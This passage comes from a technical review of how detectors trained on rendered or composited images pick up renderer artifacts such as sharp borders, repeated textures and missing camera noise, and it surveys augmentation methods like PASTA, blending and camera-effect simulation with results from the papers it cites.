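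log-odds = s · ln(0.9/0.1) + r · ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 2.20 s + 4.60 r

The second weight is larger, so the sum always has the sign of r, and shape affects only the classifier's confidence. If the shape points to a car and the border to background, the sum is 2.20 − 4.60 = −2.40, which means odds of 11 to 1 for background.

| Which cue is right | Share of rendered regions | Share of real regions |
|---|---|---|
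| Both | 89.1% | 45% |
| Only the renderer cue | 9.9% | 5% |
| Only the shape cue | 0.9% | 45% |
| Neither | 0.1% | 5% |

The classifier is right whenever the renderer's border cue is right, so its accuracy is 89.1 + 9.9 = 99% on rendered regions and 45 + 5 = 50% on real ones. Shape alone would give 90% on both. Training on rendered images favours the border because it is nine points more accurate there, and those images give no evidence that it is 40 points less accurate on real ones.

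The classifier is also overconfident. When both cues agree, its log-odds have a magnitude of 6.8, which means it assigns its answer a probability of 99.9%, but on real images that answer is right only 90% of the time.

A cue such as sharp borders can be right half the time in real images either because it appears at random or because it never appears. If it never appears, r is −1 for every region, so the classifier always answers "background" and misses every car while still being right half the time.

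Suppose the developer renders the scenes again, with sharp borders equally common on cars and on background. The renderer cue is then right 50% of the time in training, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The classifier follows shape and scores 90% everywhere. Domain randomization is meant to achieve this, and adding real images also weakens the cue. For an ideal classifier, lowering the renderer cue's accuracy below 90% would be enough, because shape would then have the larger weight and decide every answer. A neural network may need a larger reduction, since Hermann and colleagues found that networks can follow an easy cue that is less reliable than the alternative.

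Real detectors have more than one sound cue, which reduces the damage. Three independent cues that are each right 90% of the time have a combined weight of 6.59, so they outweigh the border whenever all three agree. The classifier then gets 86% on real regions, though a majority vote of the three sound cues would get 97%. Assuming independence is optimistic, because whatever hides a car's wheels often hides its windows too.

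*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) contains an experiment with nearly the same structure. A network had to tell handwritten digits below five from the others. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicted its label 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data, 90% in the other and 10% in the test data. A network trained in the ordinary way got 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. Its test score is below chance because the link between colour and label had reversed, whereas the renderer cue in the calculation only becomes uninformative. A network given the same digits in grey got about 73% on both the training and test data.

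### How to show that a detector relies on an artifact

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The test with grey digits uses the same method on a network, changing only the suspected cue and observing the effect.

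With a renderer, the direct way to measure an artifact's effect is to render the same scenes with and without it, train detectors on each version and test them on the same real images, as Sudhakar and colleagues did for faults in 3D models. Any difference beyond the usual variation between training runs comes from the artifact. Hofmeijer and colleagues call this use of synthetic data a probe, and note that researchers have explored it far less than training on synthetic data.

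If removing the artifact improves the detector, the artifact was harmful, but it may have acted as a shortcut or as an image-wide shift. To find out which, the developer can make another version of the scenes that keeps the sharp borders on cars and adds them to signs, bins and trees. The images then contain at least as much of the artifact as before, but it no longer sets cars apart from other objects. If this change improves the detector on real images, that is good evidence of a shortcut.

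Another test adds the artifact to real images, so that everything else in them stays real. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) does this by adding artificial marks, such as small squares, to real medical images. The researchers varied how strongly the marks were associated with one class in the training set and made them equally common in both classes in the test set. A model that relied on the marks would lose accuracy on that test set. For driving, the equivalent would be to sharpen the borders of real cars in the training photographs, then test on photographs where sharp borders are equally common on cars and background objects.

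This design depends on the link between the artifacts and the label. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) removed that link by adding artifacts to all classes alike. They added noise to real photographs and had the image generator Stable Diffusion remove it, which introduced the generator's artifacts but kept most of the content, and then trained a classifier on the results. Any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy on aircraft types, but accuracy on the broader classes of ImageNet hardly changed until the treatment reached a strength of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Photographs treated at that strength were still much better training data than fully generated images, so part of the gap between real and generated images came from wrong content, such as an Airbus with the wrong number of engines. Because the artifacts did not predict the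 label, the loss on aircraft is evidence of image-wide damage and not of a shortcut.

Developers can also remove an artifact from synthetic images after rendering, for example by blending the cut edges of objects pasted into photographs. This repair may introduce a new artifact, because blurring an edge also blurs the object.

Another test takes less compute because it needs no retraining. The developer shows the trained detector images in which the cues conflict, such as a patch of empty road with a sharp border or a car without one, and counts the false alarms and misses. Odd images can confuse a detector for other reasons, so this test needs a control, such as an equally strong change unrelated to the suspected cue.

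Some common forms of evidence that a detector relies on an artifact are weaker. Geirhos and colleagues suggest revealing a shift between two datasets by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier can separate rendered from real cars, the renderer has left a detectable mark, but the detector may not use it. Maps of the pixels that most affect a detector's output don't show which property of those pixels matters.

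*Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method with a similar limit. Software that composes an image can record which pixels came from the target object. The method uses this record to penalize a model when its class score is sensitive to any other pixels, and Nagano and colleagues report gains in image classification and object localization. The penalty could keep a detector from relying on roadside texture, but not from relying on a material used only on cars, because those pixels belong to the target object.

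### Why a low score on real images is not enough

Researchers often infer a shortcut from a poor real-world score. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on images from the generator Flux.2 Dev scored 30.0 mAP on a camouflaged test set, while one trained on images from another generator, Qwen, scored 54.9. The paper attributes the low score to overfitting to generation artifacts that real images lack. That may be right, and the large difference shows that the choice of generator matters. But generators can also differ in the objects, poses and backgrounds they produce, and the scores alone can't separate these causes.

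The two-cue example has the same ambiguity. A detector that ignored the renderer cue would also score 50% on real regions if its shape cue worked only in rendered images, perhaps because the 3D models were crude. Breaking the link between borders and cars would fix a detector that relied on the renderer cue but not this one, which needs better 3D models of cars. Image-wide shifts, missing kinds of road user and badly matched boxes can also lower a detector's score.

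### Tang and Jia's test on controlled renders

Tang and Jia (2023), in *A New Benchmark*, looked for shortcuts in rendered data, where they controlled every setting. Their task was image classification with ten object classes, so the network named one object per image and drew no boxes. They rendered 3D models with random materials, light, distance and viewpoint, and placed each on a random background image. One network trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 120,000 images, while another got a new image every time, 12.8 million in all. They tested both on new renders of the same kind, on renders without backgrounds, and on real photographs. The figures below are the percentage of correct answers for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. Strong augmentation means random crops and colour changes during training.

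| Training images | Augmentation | New renders | Background removed | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000, reused | None | 87.63 | 78.55 | 23.35 |
| 120,000, reused | Strong | 94.86 | 95.33 | 42.24 |
| 12.8 million, used once | None | 98.19 | 96.39 | 25.04 |
| 12.8 million, used once | Strong | 96.26 | 96.50 | 42.82 |

In the last row, the network did as well without a background as with one, and Tang and Jia conclude from this that their models did not learn shortcuts based on context. That holds for that row, but in the first row accuracy fell by nine points when the background was removed. Backgrounds were random, so on average they did not predict the class. In a fixed set of images, though, some classes will happen to appear more often with certain backgrounds, and a network that sees the same images repeatedly can learn these coincidences. The drop may also be partly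 due to the network being unfamiliar with blank backgrounds.

The test covers only the background, because any marks the renderer left on the objects were present in all the rendered test images. Most of those marks probably couldn't have served as shortcuts in this classification task. Every picture had a rendered object pasted onto a background, so a pasted border was equally common in all ten classes, and the random materials weren't tied to any class. For a detector, the same border would separate object from background and could be an excellent shortcut. The result therefore can't be carried over to detection, even though the rendering method is similar to one that detector developers use.

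Even the best network scored only 42.82% on real photographs, less than half its score on new renders. Background shortcuts can't explain that gap, and class-specific materials are unlikely to. Other possible causes include image-wide differences in appearance, a limited number of 3D models, and real photographs simply being harder. When Tang and Jia kept doubling the size of the fixed training set, accuracy on new renders became nearly perfect, but accuracy on real photographs barely improved over the last few doublings.

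They also fixed one setting at a time in sets of 120,000 images and tested on fully randomized renders, where baseline accuracy was 87.63%. Giving every object a plastic material lowered accuracy to 50.29%, and using a single camera position lowered it to about 25–34%. Fixing the position of the light lowered it by about one point. These scores come from rendered test images, so they don't show which setting matters most on real images.

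Training with blank backgrounds produced the most uneven results. The network scored 94.75% on new images without a background and 17.68% on images with one. The blank background was the same for all ten classes, so it could not have been a cue to any of them, but the network had never had to separate an object from its surroundings.

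## Repeated textures and missing fine detail

A renderer draws every surface from a limited stock of 3D models and textures, so a rendered street contains many more exact copies than a real one. Suppose an artist covers a road with an asphalt texture that is 1,024 pixels wide and represents a square of ground four metres wide. A road 200 metres long and 8 metres wide needs 100 copies, so each crack in the texture appears 100 times. Artists hide the repetition with stains and patches, which also come from a limited stock.

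The texture image also limits the detail. Each of its pixels covers about 4 millimetres of road, while a camera pixel may cover only 2 millimetres of a surface two metres away. The engine blends neighbouring texture pixels to fill the gaps, so the road looks smooth where a photograph would show grit.

Synthetic driving datasets repeat the same car models. If 10,000 images show eight cars each and the simulator has 16 vehicle models, as CARLA's first release did, each model appears about 5,000 times. Random paint changes the colour but not the grille, the headlights or the gaps between the panels.

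A network can exploit this because its early layers slide small filters over the image, and each filter responds most strongly to one pattern. A few filters tuned to one exact grille lower the training error on thousands of cars, but they may respond weakly to grilles that the game doesn't have. Smooth road could provide a subtler shortcut, because if the asphalt has almost no fine detail, any region with fine detail is probably an object. A detector that relied on this would raise false alarms at cracks, leaves and patched tar.

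### Amplitude and phase

The Fourier transform is one way to look for missing detail without inspecting every texture. It rewrites an image as an exact sum of striped patterns, each with its own stripe width, direction, amplitude and phase. The amplitude is the contrast between the light and dark stripes, and the phase is how far the stripes are shifted sideways. Patterns with broad stripes have a low frequency and represent gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark road. Patterns with stripes a few pixels wide have a high frequency and represent asphalt grain, leaves and sharp edges.

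Phase mostly determines what an image shows, because an edge appears where many patterns line up. Amplitude has more to do with how the image looks, so a developer can alter its look by changing amplitudes while the cars stay inside their labelled boxes. In photographs, amplitude falls steadily with frequency f, roughly as 1/f^γ, where γ is a constant fitted to the data.

### What the measurement shows

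In *PASTA*, Chattopadhyay, Sarangmath and colleagues (2022) compared the amplitudes of rendered and real images. For each image, they took the logarithm of every amplitude, divided the frequencies into low, middle and high bands, and computed the standard deviation within each band. They then averaged the results over each dataset. In the high band, the standard deviation was smaller for the 2016 Grand Theft Auto V images than for the real street photographs in Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary. The same was true of SYNTHIA, another rendered street dataset, and of VisDA-C, which contains renders of single objects. The results also held with five, seven or nine bands.

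The measurement shows that the strengths of the fine patterns are more even in a rendered image than in a photograph, but not that rendered images lack fine detail. Halving the strength of every fine pattern in an image would leave the score unchanged, because it subtracts the same amount from each logarithm. Amplitudes of 4, 8 and 16, for example, have the same spread as amplitudes of 2, 4 and 8.

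It also does not detect repetition. An exactly tiled texture seen straight on has strong amplitudes at the frequencies that fit the tile and almost none in between, which would make the spread larger. On a road seen at a slant, the tiles shrink with distance, which weakens this effect.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the difference a likely result of rendering and suggest that rendered roads have less fine variation than real ones. Hofmeijer and colleagues repeat this explanation in their review, also calling it likely. Sensor noise and image compression may contribute too, since they change the fine patterns in photographs. The measurement covers whole images and doesn't compare cars with their backgrounds, so it is evidence of an image-wide difference, not of a shortcut.

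### How PASTA changes an image

Proportional Amplitude Spectrum Training Augmentation (PASTA) randomly varies the amplitude spectra of rendered images during training, leaving their labels valid.

The method first applies the Fourier transform to each colour channel and separates amplitude from phase. For every frequency [m, n], where m and n count how often the pattern repeats down and across the image, it then draws a random factor from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation

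σ[m, n] = (2α · √((m² + n²) / (H² + W²)))^k + β

H and W are the height and width of the image in pixels. The method multiplies each amplitude by its factor and rebuilds the image with the original phase. The constant β sets the minimum jitter for all frequencies, while α and k control how fast the jitter grows as the patterns get finer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use α = 3, k = 2 and β = 0.25.

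Sim10k images are 1,914 by 1,052 pixels, according to *GCISG* (2022), so √(H² + W²) is about 2,184. Take a pattern that repeats 20 times across the width, or once every 96 pixels:

σ = (6 · 20 / 2,184)² + 0.25 ≈ 0.003 + 0.25 ≈ 0.25

For a pattern that repeats 480 times, or about once every four pixels:

σ = (6 · 480 / 2,184)² + 0.25 ≈ 1.74 + 0.25 = 1.99

In the broad pattern, about two thirds of the factors lie between 0.75 and 1.25, so the change is mild. In the fine pattern, factors of 3 and −1 are common, and about 31% of all factors are negative. A negative factor swaps the light and dark stripes, which is the same as shifting the phase by half a cycle. The published algorithm does not prevent this, so PASTA leaves the phase intact for broad patterns but partly scrambles it for fine ones.

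Because the factors are new each time, the same asphalt or grille looks different whenever the network sees it. Copies within one image still match each other, because a perfect tiling has no patterns that vary from copy to copy, and multiplying an absent pattern by any factor leaves it absent.

PASTA also doesn't make game images match photographs, so it is closer to domain randomization than to realistic rendering. In the Grand Theft Auto V images, it raised the spread from 0.40 to 0.50 in the low-frequency band, from 0.33 to 0.51 in the middle band and from 0.30 to 0.52 in the high band. After the jitter, the spread grows with frequency, whereas it shrinks with frequency in every dataset that Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured, real or rendered.

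### Results on a detector

Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on Sim10k and tested it on cars in the Cityscapes validation set. They compared PASTA with two generic augmentations. Photometric distortion randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue and reorders the colour channels. RandAugment applies several operations picked at random from a fixed list, which they limited to operations that don't change the geometry. The scores are mAP@0.5, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two backbone sizes.

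| Augmentation | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Only resizing and flipping | 39.4 | 43.3 |
| Photometric distortion | 51.5 | 52.2 |
| RandAugment | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| PASTA | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Photometric distortion and PASTA | 58.0 | 56.6 |
| RandAugment and PASTA | 58.3 | 59.9 |

PASTA was the best single augmentation with the smaller backbone, but RandAugment beat it by two points with the larger one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report how much scores varied over three training runs for segmentation (classifying every pixel) but not for detection, so detection differences of two or three points may be partly chance.

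Generic augmentation accounts for most of the improvement. With ResNet-50, RandAugment gained 13.4 points alone and 18.9 with PASTA. Photometric distortion gained 12.1 points, even though it changes colours across the whole image and so leaves identical patches of asphalt identical. A large part of the original loss therefore had little to do with repeated textures.

The plain detector was also easy to improve because its training varied neither colour nor light. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* (2026), a study of cowpea flowers and pods, notes that standard training pipelines for detectors now include colour jitter and mosaic, which combines several training images into one. The YOLOv10 detectors that VCR and colleagues trained on Sim10k scored between 51.2 and 56.5 before any adaptation. A more useful figure for a developer today is the gain from adding PASTA to an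 augmentation already in use, which was between 2.7 and 6.5 points in these experiments.

A Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 trained on labelled Cityscapes images scored 70.4. The best combination in the table raised the plain detector's score from 43.3 to 59.9, closing about three fifths of the gap. The 70.4 comes from another group's paper, so a different training recipe may account for some of the remaining 10.5 points.

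### Testing the explanation

If game images lack variation mainly in their fine patterns, jitter should help most there. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this by setting α to 0, which gives every frequency the same σ. Compared with full PASTA, this lowered the ResNet-50 detector's score by 3.4 points and the segmentation score by 3.89 points of mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes. Stronger jitter on fine patterns therefore helps, but the detector with uniform jitter still reached about 52.9, level with RandAugment, so uniform jitter accounted for 13.5 points of PASTA's 16.9-point gain.

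They also reversed the pattern in segmentation, with the strongest jitter on the low frequencies. The average score on the three real datasets fell to 8.90 mIoU, compared with 27.42 for a network without such jitter. This drop may not support the theory, because reversing the pattern probably wrecked the images, and it would wreck photographs too. Broad patterns carry most of an image's contrast. If amplitude falls as 1/f, a pattern that repeats 20 times across the image is 24 times as strong as one that repeats 480 times, so equal jitter on it changes the picture 24 times as much.

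Comparisons with other Fourier methods are more informative. The following scores are average mIoU on real streets for a segmentation network trained on reduced-size game images.

| Change to the amplitudes | mIoU |
|---|---|
| None | 26.99 |
| Multiply all by one random factor | 30.70 |
| Replace with those of another game image | 37.52 |
| Blend with those of another game image | 39.70 |
| PASTA | 41.90 |

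Multiplying every amplitude by the same factor, which only makes the whole image brighter or darker, helped little. Blending in amplitudes from another image of the same game helped almost as much as PASTA, although those amplitudes cannot add variation that the game lacks. Much of the gain may come from making amplitude unreliable as a cue, whether or not the new amplitudes resemble those of real streets.

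The per-class results also fit the texture explanation only partly. The scores below are intersection over union on Cityscapes for a ResNet-50 segmentation network trained on game images.

| Class | No added augmentation | RandAugment | PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 45.1 | 58.5 | 84.1 |
| Building | 56.8 | 56.3 | 80.5 |
| Sky | 38.9 | 45.1 | 81.8 |
| Person | 58.2 | 57.8 | 66.0 |
| Car | 61.0 | 83.7 | 85.9 |

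Chattopadhyay and colleagues point to the gain on road, where one would expect poor texture to matter. But the gain was even larger on sky, which has little texture. On cars, RandAugment had already achieved nearly all of the improvement. Mapillary shows the same pattern, with RandAugment and PASTA scoring 81.3 and 83.3 on cars, 59.6 and 83.0 on road, and 51.7 and 93.3 on sky. PASTA's advantage seems to lie mostly in large surfaces, which a detector doesn't have to label, though it must avoid false alarms on them. The eight-point advantage on people is more relevant to safety, but Sim10k has boxes only for cars, so the detection experiment doesn't show whether pedestrian detectors would benefit similarly.

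Results also depend on the renderer. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained on SYNTHIA instead of Grand Theft Auto V, PASTA scored 31.77 mIoU, below RandAugment's 32.30, even though the high-frequency band also varies less in SYNTHIA than in photographs.

If missing variation explains the gains, Fourier augmentation should help less when the training images are photographs. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) provides some evidence of this from detectors. The paper includes FACT, which blends amplitudes between images, and FSDR, which randomizes only selected frequencies.

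| Training images | Tested on | Plain training | FACT | FSDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K and Cityscapes with simulated fog | Cityscapes | 37.2 | 34.8 | 36.9 |
| Cityscapes, with and without simulated fog | BDD100K | 24.8 | 26.2 | 26.8 |

The changes range from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 2.0, far less than the 12.7 points the game-trained segmentation network gained from blending amplitudes. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the task, the network and the starting scores all differ. A cleaner test would train the same detector once on photographs and once on game images, with and without PASTA. To test repetition itself, a developer could render the same streets with ten asphalt textures and with a thousand, train a detector on each set, and compare the two on real roads. The nearest evidence comes from Sudhakar and colleagues' experiment with household objects, in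 which blurred textures did harm. That shows texture detail can matter a great deal, but not that repetition does.

### Later methods

*Synthetica* (2024) trains detectors for robots on synthetic data. It applies PASTA with a probability of 0.30, alongside a dozen other augmentations, including colour changes, compression and random backgrounds.

PASTA uses the same three constants for every renderer and camera. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits* criticizes fixed ranges like these because they contain no information about how a particular renderer differs from a particular camera. Its method searches for the augmentation settings that bring synthetic images closest to unlabelled real ones. Unlike PASTA, it needs some real images from the target domain.

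*Generalized Diffusion Detector* (He, Ji and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector on a large image model, the frozen image generator Stable Diffusion. The detector adds a little noise to the image in five steps, passes each noisy version through the generator and gives the generator's internal features to a detection head. Trained on Sim10k, it scored up to 64.5 on cars in Cityscapes. Its confidence also matched how often it was right more closely, with a calibration error of 8.7% against 20.2% for a plain Faster R-CNN. But it needs 789 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

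He and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 to imitate the slow detector. The trained Faster R-CNN runs at normal speed and scored 59.7, up from 37.4 for their plain version. RandAugment with PASTA had reached 59.9 with the same type of detector and backbone three years earlier. He and colleagues leave PASTA out of their comparison, where the best earlier method without real target images scored 43.0. The training recipes differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but an elaborate method should beat a simple augmentation.

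Their ablation, which removed parts of the method one at a time, supports the same conclusion. For detectors trained on Cityscapes and tested on BDD100K, augmentation alone raised the score from 25.4 to 36.2, imitation alone to 38.1, and both together to 46.3. The augmentations included one that swaps amplitudes between training images.

Zhang, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Style-Debiased Object Detection via Label-Consistent Training across Multiple Styles*, go further and replace the look of every surface. They used a commercial image generator to redraw each training image in up to 20 styles, such as oil painting, pixel art, stained glass and building blocks. People compared every new image with its original, and the team regenerated any image in which an object had moved, vanished or changed shape. During training, the detector receives an original and three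 restyled versions, and a loss term pulls its features for the restyled versions towards those for the original. A cue that exists only in the renderer's textures is then of little use, because it disappears in the restyled versions.

With 6,000 training scenes from the simulated dataset RealDriveSim, this gave 43.5 mAP@0.5 on Cityscapes and 30.9 on BDD100K. That is 1.7 and 7.3 points more than the diffusion-guided detector of He and colleagues with the same training images. These scores cover several classes, so they can't be compared with the car scores on Sim10k. With YOLOv8x, a one-stage detector, the restyled images added 2.5 points. Restyling changes colour and light as well as texture, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

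## Object borders, noise and the camera

Even with better textures, a rendered frame would differ from a photograph, because a camera changes the light it receives. The lens blurs it, the sensor measures it with errors, and software edits and compresses the result. A renderer leaves all of this out unless a developer adds it. Pasting an object into a photograph also leaves a border that no camera would produce, and a detector can learn to look for the border instead of the object.

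### What a camera does to an image

Light first passes through the lens, which softens edges by spreading each point of the scene over several pixels. The lens also bends each colour by a slightly different amount, so the red, green and blue parts of the picture differ a little in size and position. This causes coloured fringes where dark areas meet light ones.

Each pixel of the sensor then counts the light that reaches it, up to a maximum. A headlight or a bright sky can exceed the maximum, and the detail there is lost. The count also varies by chance, which is called shot noise. If a pixel receives N photons on average, the standard deviation between exposures is √N. At 10,000 photons that is 100, or 1% of the signal, and at 100 photons it is 10, or 10%, which is one reason night photographs look grainy. The electronics add read noise, which doesn't depend on the amount of light.

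Most sensors measure only one colour per pixel, in a mosaic of red, green and blue. Software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, so noise in one pixel spreads to others and forms small blotches instead of separate specks. The software then corrects the colours for the light source, adjusts the contrast and usually compresses the file. JPEG compression splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards some of the fine detail in each.

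### Why pasted objects have unnatural borders

Where a car meets the background in a photograph, the pixels on the border collect light from both:

pixel = a · object + (1 − a) · background

Here a is the share of the pixel's light that comes from the object. Suppose a car has a brightness of 40 and the wall behind it has 200. With lens blur, a row of pixels across the border might have a = 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, which gives 40, 56, 120, 184 and 200. A program that cuts the car out with a hard edge allows only a = 1 or a = 0, so the same row becomes 40, 40, 40, 200 and 200. The early layers of a network can easily detect a jump of 160 between neighbouring pixels, and the photograph around the car contains few such jumps.

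An inaccurate cut-out leaves another mark, such as a thin strip of the old background around the object. In a fully rendered street, everything has hard borders, so hard borders are less useful for locating the cars.

### The test with pasted kitchen objects

In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) tested how such borders affect a detector. They cut household products, such as a particular brand of rice or cereal, out of photographs and pasted them at random into photographs of indoor scenes. They trained Faster R-CNN, pretrained on COCO, on these composites and tested it on real photographs of kitchens that they had not used for training or for making the composites.

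The objects were pasted in several ways. Gaussian blending blurs the border. Poisson blending recomputes the object's pixels to match the background at the border while preserving the differences between neighbouring pixels, which also changes the object's colour and light. One set mixed plain pasting with both kinds of blending. The last set was also mixed, but it repeated each scene several times with only the blending changed.

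Kassel and Werman (2021) repeated the experiment in *DeePaste* and added their own method, which removes a thin ring of pixels around each pasted object and uses an inpainting network to fill the gap. The scores are mAP@0.5 on the real kitchens.

| Treatment of the border | Dwibedi and colleagues | Kassel and Werman |
|---|---|---|
| No blending | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| Gaussian | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| Poisson | 58.4 | 59.2 |
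| Mixed | 72.4 | – |
| Mixed, each scene repeated | 73.7 | 73.9 |
| Inpainted | – | 73.7 |
| Mixed with inpainting, each scene repeated | – | 77.8 |

The training sets had the same kinds of objects and backgrounds, so the difference of nearly eight points between plain pasting and the repeated scenes comes from the borders. The two columns differ by less than a point in every row that both teams measured.

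Dwibedi and colleagues found that training on a mix of blending methods worked better than training on any single one, although the mix included plain pasting and Poisson blending, the two that did worst on their own. If only a cleaner border mattered, the best single method should have beaten the mix. The result is consistent with the detector having used the border as a cue, which became less useful when the border varied.

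Poisson blending probably did badly for a different reason. Kassel and Werman observe that it often hides large parts of the object. Blending can thus damage an object's appearance as well as repair its border. Compared with plain pasting, Poisson blending lowered the score for a packet of rice from 57.7 to 20.7 but raised the score for a box of popcorn from 59.0 to 73.5.

### Why repeating the scene helps

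Suppose a detector scores an object by adding its evidence from appearance to w · b, where b is the sharpness of the object's border and w is a learned weight. Training minimizes the squared error between this score and the correct score of 1. If every border in the training data is equally sharp, with b = 1, the detector can reach zero error with w = 1 and no evidence from appearance.

Suppose the same scene appears three times, with b = 1, 0.5 and 0. The border alone gives scores of w, 0.5w and 0, and no choice of w makes all three equal to 1. The best choice is w = 1.2, which leaves an average squared error of 0.4. The object's appearance is the same in all three versions, so a detector that uses only appearance can still reach zero error. In general, variation in b adds w² · Var(b) to the error, and training can remove this term only by shrinking w.

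Mixing blending methods without repeating scenes has a similar effect on average. But the sharp and soft borders then belong to different scenes, and a large network can reduce its error by memorizing scenes. Repeating each scene with different blending prevents this, because only the borders differ between the copies. Repetition added only 1.3 points, hardly more than the differences between the two teams' results, so most of the demonstrated gain comes from mixing.

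Even with repeated scenes, a detector could learn to recognize every kind of border, since each occurs only around objects it must find. Dwibedi and colleagues addressed this by also pasting in distractors, products that the detector did not have to find, so that a pasted border no longer meant a target was present. This raised the score from 73.7 to 76.2, though the distractors also made the scenes more cluttered, which could help on its own.

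A detector trained on real kitchen photographs from the same dataset scored 86.3, so a gap of about ten points remained after all these measures. The objects were small packages that look the same in every copy, and the composites contained no rendering. The experiment is the clearest evidence that detectors exploit borders, but its numbers don't apply to cars and pedestrians.

### Rendered objects on real backgrounds

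Rozantsev, Lepetit and Fua (2014), in *On Rendering Synthetic Images for Training an Object Detector*, pasted rendered drones into real video frames. They blurred the border, added motion blur and noise to the drone, and varied how its surface reflected light. For each of a small set of real photographs, they searched automatically for the effect strengths that made a rendered copy most similar to the photograph, then reused those strengths to make new images.

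They left out one effect at a time to see which mattered, training three detectors on a mixture of real and rendered images. Two were older designs built on hand-designed edge features: a deformable part model and a detector trained with AdaBoost. The third was an early convolutional network. The scores are average precision on real images, from 0 to 1.

| Rendered images added to the real ones | Part model | AdaBoost | Network |
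|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| All effects | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Without border blur | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Without motion blur | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Without noise | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Without varied surface reflection | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Rozantsev and colleagues conclude that each effect clearly helps. This is true for the part model, but the network lost at most 0.01 when border blur, motion blur or noise was left out. The real images in its training set may have kept it from relying on artifacts found only in the rendered ones. The network also gained only modestly from the rendered images, so there was little improvement to lose.

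Their search also showed images that look alike to a person, or match pixel by pixel, aren't necessarily good training data. When the program chose the strengths by comparing pixel values, all three detectors did worse than with real images alone. Comparing images by the features each detector used gave the best results.

Lepetit, Hinterstoisser and colleagues (2017) found in *On Pre-Trained Image Features and Synthetic Images for Deep Learning* that border blur also matters for modern networks. They rendered ten objects with simple shading onto cluttered photographs, added noise to each object, and blurred the object together with the adjacent background pixels. The blur improved results greatly, while the noise helped little and its effect depended on the camera.

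Lepetit and colleagues also tried mixing kinds of blending, as Dwibedi and colleagues had done, and found no significant improvement. This conflicts with the kitchen result less than it seems to, because Lepetit's team kept the feature-extracting layers frozen at weights learned from photographs, so those layers could not develop new filters for pasted borders. Without freezing, results depended heavily on the camera. The detector with the larger of their two backbones scored 0.374 mAP, averaged over loose and strict overlap thresholds, on images from one camera and 0.000 on images from the other.

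### Rendered cars on real streets

*Augmented Reality Meets Computer Vision* is the closest driving counterpart to the kitchen test. It placed 28 car models into 200 street photographs, making 20 versions of each photograph with about five added cars per version, and trained a network to outline every car. The rendered cars needed post-processing because they lacked the camera's blur and colour fringes.

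Leaving out the post-processing lowered the score. It made very little difference whether the car paint reflected the actual surroundings, the surroundings from another place on the same drive, or nothing. A person would notice a wrong reflection sooner than missing lens blur, but the network depended more on the small camera effects. The post-processing also adjusted colour and contrast, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop in score came from borders.

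Unlike the kitchen composites, these photographs already contained real, labelled cars with natural borders. A network that relied only on pasted borders would have missed those cars, so training favoured learning what cars look like.

The network reached an average precision of 49.7 on real streets, against 42.8 for one trained only on Virtual KITTI and 48.2 for one trained on Virtual KITTI and then on the 200 real photographs. Faster R-CNN detectors ranked similarly. The researchers also put the same mixture of real and rendered cars onto different backgrounds. Black backgrounds gave poor results, random photographs were better, Virtual KITTI streets were better still, and real streets were best. Real streets have both the right content and the right camera effects, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

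### Simulating the camera on rendered streets

In a fully rendered street, a developer can apply camera effects to the whole frame. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, did this for car detectors, in the order in which a camera produces the effects:

output = colour(noise(exposure(blur(fringing(image)))))

The fringing step enlarges the green channel slightly and shifts all three channels. The blur step averages each pixel with its neighbours. The noise step follows the sensor's colour mosaic and adds two kinds of noise, only one of which grows with brightness. The last step shifts the overall colour, as a camera's colour correction might.

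The exposure step shows how a camera loses information. It assumes that a pixel's brightness I depends on the incoming light S through

I = 255 / (1 + e^(−A·S))

where A sets the contrast. To re-expose a picture, the program solves for S, adds a constant and converts back. With A = 1, pixels of 200 and 250 correspond to S = 1.29 and S = 3.91. Adding 1 to both turns them into 232 and 253. A difference of 50 has shrunk to 21, and part of a white car may vanish against a bright sky.

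Carlson and colleagues made one altered copy of each training image, choosing the strength of the alterations at random, and trained Faster R-CNN on the originals and copies together. They tested on 1,480 real KITTI images and reported AP for cars at an overlap of 0.5. They also altered real training photographs in the same way.

| Training images | Unaltered only | With camera effects | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
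| Virtual KITTI, 2,975 | 54.60 | 61.88 | 7.28 |
| Virtual KITTI, 21,000 | 58.25 | 62.52 | 4.27 |
| Grand Theft Auto V, 2,975 | 46.83 | 51.24 | 4.41 |
| Grand Theft Auto V, 21,000 | 49.80 | 55.85 | 6.05 |
| Cityscapes (real), 2,975 | 62.69 | 64.93 | 2.24 |
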